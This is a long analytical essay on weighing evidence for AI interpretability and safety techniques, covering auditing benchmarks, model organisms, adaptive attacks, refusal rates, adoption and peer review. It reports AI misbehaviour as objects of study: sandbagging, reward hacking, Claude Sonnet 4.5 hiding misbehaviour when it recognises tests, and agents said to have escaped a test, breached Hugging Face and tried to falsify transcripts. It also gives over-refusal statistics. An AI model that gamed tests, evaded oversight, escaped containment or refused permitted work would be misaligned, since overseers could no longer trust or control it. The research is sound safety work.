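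One case study shows how easily a tool can seem more important than it is. The agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with either of two tools that don't look inside the model. The biased model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so it's a weak test of how well the tools work on new models.

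A tool can also fail because the agent uses it badly. In two thirds of the audits where the agent could use plain text completion, it never did. When SAE features clearly indicated that the model cheats on programming tests, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A stronger agent might do better with the same tools, so these scores measure the tool and the auditor together.

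All 56 models had a problem to find, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The success rates therefore measure how often a tool helps an auditor find a real problem, but not how often it leads to false accusations. This matters particularly for honesty steering, which often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour.

### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Casper and colleagues had already warned that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response, which could make the trigger much easier to find than a real bug. Similarly, training a language model on a narrow topic can leave traces of it in the model's activations even when the conversation is about something else. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can list the concepts active as the model begins its answer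 and pick one that appears nowhere in the conversation.

Natural behaviour needn't leave such a trace, because its cause is often in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An agent looked for surprising responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

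Each experiment gave the researchers a question with a known answer, namely whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if it changed it by at most 15. A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the answer. It worked either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools:

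- an activation oracle
- an SAE
- a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic (2026) introduced. In an NLA, one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description.

None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two models tested. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when Claude Fable 5 tuned each tool's prompts and settings overnight, it couldn't produce an improvement either. The negative result is fairly credible because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and his three co-authors had all worked on NLAs, so they had good reason to want the tools to succeed.

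The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The trial doesn't cover methods that change activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment. No one knows how many of the questions a perfect tool could have answered.

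Supporters of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses that people can then check. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but they show why a trial of hypothesis generation also needs a baseline.

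In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a model has made something up without saying so. Scores on every task rose early in training, but some could fall with longer training. Anthropic's own measures had suggested that NLA descriptions become more informative as training continues. As with SAEs, better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful tool.

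#### How the planting method changes the result

Model organisms are models that researchers have deliberately given a behaviour in order to study it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on the method used to plant the behaviour. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

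Even so, some versions were far easier to audit than others. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models the researchers had trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in fresh models trained on the first models' answers. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into one stage of a model's normal training, usually produced models that were among the hardest to audit. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

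*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting a behaviour can also make the auditor's job harder, by damaging the model in ways that hide the behaviour. One published set of models had learned to give only yes-or-no answers about whether to buy a car, so when an auditor asked for a reason, the models gave none. Among 19 of the quirky models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those that kept more of their general knowledge were easier to audit with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely words. The correlation was 0.76.

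Taylor and colleagues also note that the red team directly trained their sandbaggers to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. They add that a model that decided for itself to sandbag might write down its plan, which would make it easier to catch, or actively resist attempts to bring out its abilities, which would make it harder to catch.

Finding one planted behaviour is good evidence that a tool can find something, but weak evidence about how often it would find a problem that nobody planted. Results from several planting methods are more informative, especially if the ranking of the tools stays the same across them. Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. both recommend using several methods, and neither group found a ranking that stayed the same across all their tests.

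### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Inventors of a defence often first test it against existing attacks. This is a weak test because those attacks were aimed at other systems. A defence can block all of them by reacting to some incidental feature they share, and a real attacker who notices this will avoid the feature. An adaptive attack tests for this weakness because the attacker knows how the defence works.

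Surviving a serious adaptive attack can be much stronger evidence for a defence than surviving existing attacks. Suppose a strong defence has a 95% chance of surviving the existing attacks and a weak one has an 80% chance. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which is very weak evidence that the defence is strong. If their chances of surviving a serious adaptive attack are 60% and 5%, the likelihood ratio is 12.

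Research on image classifiers shows how often the weaker test misled people. Attackers can make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing a photo too slightly for a person to notice, and many researchers proposed defences against this. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Six failed completely and a seventh in part.

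After that, researchers generally accepted that they had to try adaptive attacks on their own defences. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 published defences they examined, even though most of the inventors had tried such attacks. Inventors may sincerely try to break their own defence but stop too early because they hope the attack will fail. A 2025 re-evaluation found that most of the language-model defences it tested could also be broken.

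A successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but a defence that withstands one attacker may still fail against another. The strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful attack therefore depends on who carried it out, how much they knew about the defence, how long they tried, and whether they had anything to gain by succeeding.

### Comparing defences at the same refusal rate

A language model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests of every kind, but this makes it less useful. Two defences are therefore comparable only if the models using them refuse about the same share of harmless requests.

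"Circuit breakers" is a defence from 2024 that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce something harmful. In a forum discussion of it, tbenthompson, who had taken part in testing the defence, distinguished where a model draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests from how hard it is to trick the model into crossing that line. The easiest way to make the model harder to trick is to move the line, which makes a defence look stronger even if the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

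To test whether the threshold for refusal had moved, tbenthompson measured how often several models refused prompts from two collections. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that are meant to look harmful. The other prompts came from 200 conversations labelled non-toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

| Model | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
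| Llama 3 | 4% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 38.5% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.5% |

On WildChat, refusals rose from 11 to 18, and some of that increase could be chance. The defence's inventors had also used WildChat and got similar figures, which make it look as if the defence causes few extra refusals. But on OR-Bench, refusals rose almost tenfold. The defended model seemed to react to alarming words instead of to what the person wanted. For example, it refused to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law".

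tbenthompson read the WildChat refusals and found that most had little to do with harm. Claude often declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, and the model that labelled the answers sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal. WildChat is therefore better for estimating how often ordinary users will notice a difference, while OR-Bench is better for detecting a change in which requests the model refuses as harmful.

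A simple calculation shows how much an increase like the one on OR-Bench could matter. Suppose a filter gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful requests follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. If the threshold is set so that the filter refuses 4% of harmless requests, it catches 60% of harmful ones. If the threshold is lowered until the filter refuses 38.5% of harmless requests, it catches 96% of harmful ones. Someone who saw only the rise from 60% to 96% would think the filter had become much better, although only its threshold had changed.

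Real attacks don't follow neat bell curves, and the extra refusals may not be the only reason circuit breakers worked. tbenthompson still considered them a major step forward and thought they generalised better than most defences. But the improvement looks smaller once we account for the extra refusals, and we can't tell how much smaller from the attack results alone.

The fairest comparison would adjust both systems until they refuse the same share of the same harmless prompts, and then attack both. This is easy with a filter, because its threshold can be moved. With a trained model, researchers could make the undefended version more cautious, perhaps by changing its instructions, until it also refused 38.5% of the OR-Bench prompts. If attacks then succeeded about as often against that version as against the defended one, the defence would have done nothing more than make the model more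 cautious.

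## Adoption by researchers and AI companies

Someone who puts a technique into a working system has usually compared it with something else first, even if only informally. Adoption can therefore be evidence that a technique did well in unpublished tests. But people also adopt techniques because the software is free or because their supervisor uses them, and adoption for those reasons is very weak evidence of a real advance.

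### When use by others is informative

Suppose a company catches requests for help with cyberattacks by having a language model read each prompt and flag the bad ones. Its engineers know how to get good results from this system, but they try a linear probe, and a year later they are still using it. If the probe had missed many attacks, the company would have suffered for it, and the engineers would probably have gone back to the old system. By contrast, a student who uses an SAE for a course project because the tutorial came with one would have used it even if a probe worked better, so the likelihood ratio for the student's choice is close to 1.

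The company's choice is good evidence because it had a decent alternative, knew that alternative well, stood to lose if the probe failed, and kept using the probe. Continued use is usually the hardest of these for outsiders to check, since companies announce launches but seldom announce removals. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did announce one. It had released a desktop interface that let people adjust the SAE features of Meta's Llama 3, which a count of commercial uses of SAEs at the time would have included. A February 2026 note at the top of Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* says that the company has deprecated the interface. The note gives no reason, and Goodfire may have found a better product to sell, but the launch alone was weak evidence that the technique was a real advance.

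Researchers who study a technique lose less if it fails than practitioners who rely on it, because they can still publish an interesting paper about a technique that doesn't work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 survey of AI safety research, reports that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked full-time on reverse-engineering models. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* gives 50 to 100 for work on monitors that use little compute to flag hidden misalignment. These figures don't show which work was more useful, because unsolved problems attract researchers, and a method that works reliably tends to lose them as there is less left to discover.

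### Why people adopt techniques that aren't better

Free software has a large effect on what people study. Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring the insides of language models, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models on 9 November 2026 (*The Residual Stream*, 2026). That was 25 days after a much-discussed essay argued that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had believed. More people will probably study neurons now, even if the essay is wrong, because looking one up has become so easy. Google DeepMind's free collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope, probably had a similar effect. Kantamneni and colleagues, Chanin, and Jørgensen and Hansen all studied SAEs on Gemma models.

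Training programmes strengthen the effect. An applicant to one of them made the study *do we need sparsity afterall* in about 20 hours with free tools. That is a sensible test, but it leaves little time for comparing tools, so the choice of tools mostly reflects what was available. People who get into a programme then learn their mentors' methods, and some become mentors themselves. Fashion has a similar effect, since a popular technique has more possible collaborators and readers.

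The most serious distortion comes from attempts that nobody reports. Suppose 40 teams try a technique that doesn't help, and four get encouraging results by luck. If only those four publish, a reader finds four successes and no failures, and can't tell that chance would produce this without knowing how many teams tried. Smith and colleagues published their negative results on SAEs as informal notes, which they didn't consider a good fit for a paper. They belonged to a well-known team with plenty of readers, but a student with the same result might have told only a supervisor.

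### The rise and reduction of SAE research

SAEs spread quickly after Anthropic published a paper on them in October 2023. "Towards Monosemanticity" argued that a single neuron is a poor unit for understanding a network, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. In one image classifier, for example, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. An SAE was supposed to separate such mixtures into features with one meaning each. The DeepMind team took up SAEs because they might provide an interpretable version of any activation, which would have made much of the field's work easier.

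Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that tens of millions of dollars went into the field, and that different teams then got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection.

The early enthusiasm for SAEs met almost none of the conditions that make adoption informative. Researchers had no established list of a model's concepts to compare SAEs with, and nobody's product failed when a feature had the wrong label. The large investment was a bet, and Smith and colleagues think it made the most sense when SAEs might have transformed the rest of interpretability. That seems fair, since even a 10% chance of such a change could justify a lot of work. But if researchers did the work because they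 thought success would be so valuable, the amount of work is very weak evidence that they succeeded.

In 2025 the DeepMind team decided to do less fundamental research on SAEs, partly because of its own experiment on detecting harmful requests and partly because other studies had found poor results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The few successes with clear baselines mostly came from narrow or contrived settings, such as detecting regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers write. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat the baselines should be easier to find.

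A lack of successes is usually weak evidence, but it is stronger here because many capable people had looked for successes and had good reason to publish any they found. The DeepMind team's decision is also better evidence than the earlier adoption, because the team knew both SAEs and the alternatives well and had to admit publicly that it had put much of its effort into the wrong thing. The decision isn't fully independent of the other evidence, though, because Neel Nanda was an author of both the DeepMind notes and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

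The team kept SAEs for some purposes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends them for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and credits them with helping to extract a planted hidden goal and to show that models plan ahead. When researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends building a dataset to find it instead. The team did not rule out returning to SAEs, and mentioned Matryoshka SAEs, which make a fairly small change to the training objective, as a sign that some known faults could be fixed.

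### A challenge to the premise behind SAEs

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones because those concepts rarely interfere with each other. He had helped to establish the theory, which much of the field accepted. He had worked with Chris Olah on early studies of neurons and had started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the evidence.

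According to him, the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape, which both have. Other neurons come to detect additional, related patterns during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata also re-examined the circuit used to introduce the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It was the only such circuit he and his co-authors showed, the only one he ever saw, and, as far as he knows, the only one published. Many people later built on the idea, but that did not add to the evidence from the circuit. The idea did have other support. For example, the median neuron in Anthropic's small 2023 model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes results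 like this to weak tools and the older models under study.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles.) In 2023 his OpenAI project counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but that was in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like improvement.

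Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so sampling luck can't explain the change. A looser standard might explain some of it, because the 2023 project scored how well a description predicted a neuron's activity, whereas "one main meaning" depends on what someone counts as one thing. Nanda thinks the essay defines this too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata accepts that the figure depends on such choices and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

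In November his colleagues published more careful measurements of a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. So a neuron's weak activity, which is the hardest part to explain, seems to matter fairly little. They also gave another model a written description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but this test is easy because random text rarely resembles the description. Passages that fit the description but don't activate the neuron would be a better test. In a harder test, the descriptions let a model simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. Goodfire sells interpretability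 tools, so it benefits if people believe that models are readable.

Some support came from outside the company, in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

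In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Because neurons need no extra training, they are now an obvious baseline for any new SAE.

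There is still a case for SAEs despite these results. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, but that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If that is right, the neurons can have fairly little superposition while the residual stream still has a lot, and an SAE might help there.

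### Steering in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a steering vector for this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

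The vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that SAEs did not beat this method, despite years of effort to find cleaner directions with them. The team already knew which concept it wanted, so it could write prompts for it and did not need a method that searches for concepts without labels.

Anthropic's choice meets most of the conditions for informative adoption. The company had done more than almost anyone to promote SAEs, so its researchers knew how to use them and would presumably have been glad to see them succeed. They were also auditing a model that the company was about to sell. The obvious alternative was to make the tests more realistic, but that is difficult and gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also explains that one generation of models may easily spot a test that seemed realistic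 to the previous one.

The 8% figure is harder to interpret than the choice of method. Steering only partly suppressed the recognition, so the rate without any recognition could be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved 16% of the time when it believed a situation was real and never otherwise, and steering worked in half of the tests, the audit would find 8%. Steering could also cause misbehaviour by disturbing something else in the model, and then the true rate would be lower. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that steering for honesty had a similar side effect, making models confess to things they hadn't done. Comparing the steering vector with random vectors of the same strength can help to show whether the misbehaviour comes from suppressing the recognition or from disturbing something else.

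Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test checks for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So we can't assume that suppressing a model's suspicion that it's being tested makes it behave as it would with real users.

The audit changed a conclusion, since nobody could still treat 0% as a measure of the model's alignment. Anthropic still released the model, and there is no public sign that the result changed that decision. The case has become a popular example. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents it near the start, and Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with it. These mentions all refer to the same audit of one model, so they should be counted once.

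### Probes and audits in 2026

Linear probes have the best record of use outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini, where mistakes would affect a great many users. The same DeepMind team had already found that probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and few other techniques have moved so visibly from a fair comparison to commercial use.

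A probe in a live product is designed to affect what the company blocks or reviews. But outsiders can't tell how much harm it prevents without knowing how many attacks it catches that the company's other safeguards would miss, and companies have good reasons to keep such details from attackers.

Other announcements describe what probes could do. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire says the probes make real-time detection possible at large scale. If a customer with other options were still paying for them a year later, that would be much better evidence than Goodfire's own account.

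In audits, the main users of new interpretability tools are often the people who built them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The NLAs revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. The audit shows that NLAs can help researchers diagnose a model before release, but not that the diagnosis led anyone to retrain the model, limit its use or delay its release. It also provides little evidence about whether another company, with no stake in NLAs, would choose them. In a later trial by Karvonen and colleagues, NLAs didn't improve predictions about natural behaviour, which is a reason to wait for adoption by such a company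 before judging NLAs a real advance.

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards practical work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking models down completely into understandable parts, but now gives priority to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful to monitors. Another is that Claude models have broken into real systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

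DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier, so two leading teams have reduced their most ambitious work. This is weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be, because the teams follow each other's research closely and DeepMind used Lindsey's audit to argue for its own change. Lindsey also leads a team whose budget depends on other people finding interpretability useful. Even so, both teams gave up programmes they had worked on for years, which people rarely do without a reason.

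Sometimes nobody uses a technique even where the need seems obvious. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts, although the agents had tried to find ways of falsifying them. METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small falsifications. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. OpenAI's report didn't contain them either.

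This case is weak evidence about the value of interpretability, because METR couldn't send prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators would not have read the model's activations however good the tools were, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. The case is better evidence about access, since a company that wants to examine a model's internals after an incident has to keep the model available, and preferably record some activations as it runs.

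The three methods OpenAI describes publicly in *How we measure alignment* also depend on behaviour. They are fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. But thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November 2026 the company agreed to a pilot in which Goodfire's researchers analyse the internals of its models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI has plenty of alternatives and knows them well, so keeping the arrangement after the pilot would be some evidence that the analysis is useful.

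### A forecast from 2023

In 2023 a researcher who supported activation vectors, now usually called steering vectors, predicted on LessWrong that they would become best practice if the early results held up. The researcher compared them to KV caching, a standard way to speed up language models by storing earlier calculations, and expected them to add to the benefits of prompting and fine-tuning. A sceptic in the same discussion replied that well-optimised training on human feedback would be a very strong baseline.

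Three years later, the sceptic looks closer to the truth about everyday use. Developers shape how their models behave mostly through training and prompts, and there is no sign that steering vectors have become nearly as routine as KV caching. They have proved useful where ordinary methods struggle, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where the model's behaviour was misleading because it recognised tests. The forecast was conditional, and the early results held up only in part. On AxBench, prompting and fine-tuning both steered better than the simple vectors that had attracted most of the early interest. Companies may use steering in ways they haven't disclosed, but they would struggle to hide it if it had become a standard part of running a language model.

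## Citations, votes and peer review as evidence

Most people judge a new technique by how others have reacted to it, because few will test it themselves and even fewer will wait three years to see whether companies adopt it. Praise is some evidence of quality, since good work tends to get more of it than bad work. But it is usually weaker evidence than it seems, and we can estimate roughly how weak.

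### How far praise should move a belief

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are what someone believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. Suppose one new technique in five is a real advance, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. If a respected researcher warmly praises one technique, and she is three times as likely to do that for a real advance as for anything else, the posterior odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

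Counting gives the same answer. Suppose 20 out of 100 techniques are advances. If she praises 60% of the advances and 20% of the rest, she praises 12 advances and 16 others, so 43% of the techniques she praises are advances. Her praise more than doubles the probability, but the technique still probably isn't an advance. She stays silent about 40% of the advances and 80% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 1/2, so her silence would lower the odds to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%.

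People expect a good technique to be praised, but they easily forget to ask how often the same person praises techniques that come to nothing. If someone praises 60% of techniques, whether or not they work, their praise is no evidence that a technique is good. A commenter's old comments are usually still online, so a reader can check their record in a few minutes.

A second person's praise multiplies the odds again only if it is independent of the first person's, except that both depend on how good the technique is. Five independent people with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243, raising the probability from 20% to 98%. If the other four had only read the first person's summary and trusted it, they would have praised the technique whether or not it was any good. Their praise would then have a ratio of 1, and the probability would stay at the 43% reached after the first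 person's praise.

Readers can make the same mistake with a single endorsement. If a table of results has already impressed them, someone else's praise based on that table should barely raise their confidence in the technique.

### How a crowd can know little more than two people

People who think for themselves can also end up adding no new evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In one of their examples, a referee learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. Because the referee can't judge the paper perfectly, they have reason to lean towards rejecting it too, and a third referee who hears about two rejections has even more reason to.

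In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, such as an impression from reading the paper, that is right with a fixed probability, here 70%. People see what everyone before them chose, but not the earlier signals. If the evidence is exactly balanced, they toss a coin.

1. The first person follows her own signal, so everyone can tell what it was.
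2. If the second person's signal agrees with the first person's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two made different choices, those choices cancel, and the third person is in the same position as the first. If both adopted, the third person adopts even if her own signal is bad.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same evidence that she did and also adopts, as does everyone after him.

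Step 3 needs checking because the second person may have adopted on a coin toss. If the technique is good, the first two people both adopt with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If it is bad, they both adopt with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. Two adoptions therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.595/0.195 = 3.05. The third person's bad signal has a ratio of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The combined ratio is 3.05 × 0.43 = 1.31, which is above 1, so she is right to ignore her own signal.

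Now suppose the technique really is good. After two people, there is a 59.5% chance that a herd has started to adopt it, a 19.5% chance that a herd has started to reject it, and a 21% chance that the first two disagreed and the process starts again. The herd therefore ends up right with probability 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%. In general the probability is

p(p + 1) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²).

If people followed their own signal whenever the evidence was balanced, instead of tossing a coin, the herd would be right 84.5% of the time. But a majority of 21 people who judged independently, each with the same 70% accuracy, would be right 97.4% of the time.

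So a herd of a thousand people is only slightly more reliable than one of its members. Their thousand adoptions together have a likelihood ratio of about 3, the same as the first two adoptions alone and the same as one researcher's praise in the earlier example.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose someone publishes a test that is as accurate as one private signal, and the technique does badly. The odds in favour fall from 3.05 to 1.31, and the next person with a bad private signal will reject the technique. Enthusiasm can therefore collapse after little new evidence, and anyone who sees this happen should look for what triggered it instead of counting the people who changed their minds.

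Bikhchandani and his co-authors compare this with a case where people can see all the earlier signals. The shared evidence then keeps growing, and a long enough run of bad signals will reverse an early mistake. This is a good reason to value comments above votes. Readers can learn what someone found from a comment such as "I tried it on my own data and it lost to a linear probe", while a vote shows them only what that person decided.

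Real researchers don't take turns in a fixed order, and some know much more than others. They may also care about more than being right. Neill's *Cascade Effects* distinguishes informational cascades like this one from reputational cascades, in which people join in to protect their standing. Informational cascades are clearest in laboratory experiments where people take turns guessing which urn a ball came from, because one answer is correct and they only have to find it.

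A high score on a forum like LessWrong doesn't necessarily mean that anyone checked the result. People also vote for posts because they are well written or about something important. Later readers can see a post's score before they vote, and high-scoring posts attract more readers. In LessWrong's yearly review, users reassess posts that are at least a year old. The delay helps if somebody has tested the technique in the meantime. Otherwise, the reviewers are judging the same post again, and they can see how popular it was the first time.

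### Two committees and the same paper

Peer review should be less prone to cascades, because reviewers normally write their first assessment before they read anyone else's. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees to measure how much the result depends on who reviews a paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two experiments.

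| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but other reviewers would have rejected about half of the papers each committee accepted. The 2014 estimate is rough because the committees accepted so few papers. The much larger 2021 experiment found no sign that reviewing had become less consistent, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

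In 2021, a committee accepted about 49% of the papers that the other committee accepted and 15% of those that the other rejected. Acceptance by one committee therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for the claim that another committee would accept the paper too. Rejection has a ratio of about 0.6, so a rejected paper deserves only a little less confidence than before. The ratios for the claim that a paper is a real advance could be stronger, because the second committee is also an imperfect judge, or weaker, because both committees may favor papers for the same bad reasons.

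Papers chosen for talks or "spotlights", which are meant for the best work, fared little better with the other committee than ordinary accepted papers did. The two committees chose 29 and 25 such papers and agreed on only three. In 26 of those 54 selections (48%), the other committee rejected the paper outright, compared with 51% for ordinary accepted papers. The people who chose the talks also considered how many attendees would be interested, which may explain part of this, but readers still have little reason to treat a spotlight as a sign of greater reliability.

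Agreement among a paper's reviewers can also mislead. When two committees reviewed the same papers, there were 24 cases where one unanimously wanted to accept a paper and the other unanimously wanted to reject it.

The senior reviewers whom Beygelzimer and colleagues asked about papers on which the two committees had disagreed called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. A detailed objection of that kind is worth reading even if the paper was accepted, because readers can check it.

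Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reanalyzed the 2014 data to find the source of the disagreement. They split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general generosity, and a remainder for that reviewer's opinion of that particular paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the remainder had a variance of 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share.

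Reviewers seem to disagree mostly about papers of middling quality. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) cites an analysis in which reviewers agreed at close to random rates on about 45% of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2015 and 30% in 2016.

More consistent reviewing wouldn't necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references, but their decisions would be worthless. They also checked whether review scores predicted how many citations papers had seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

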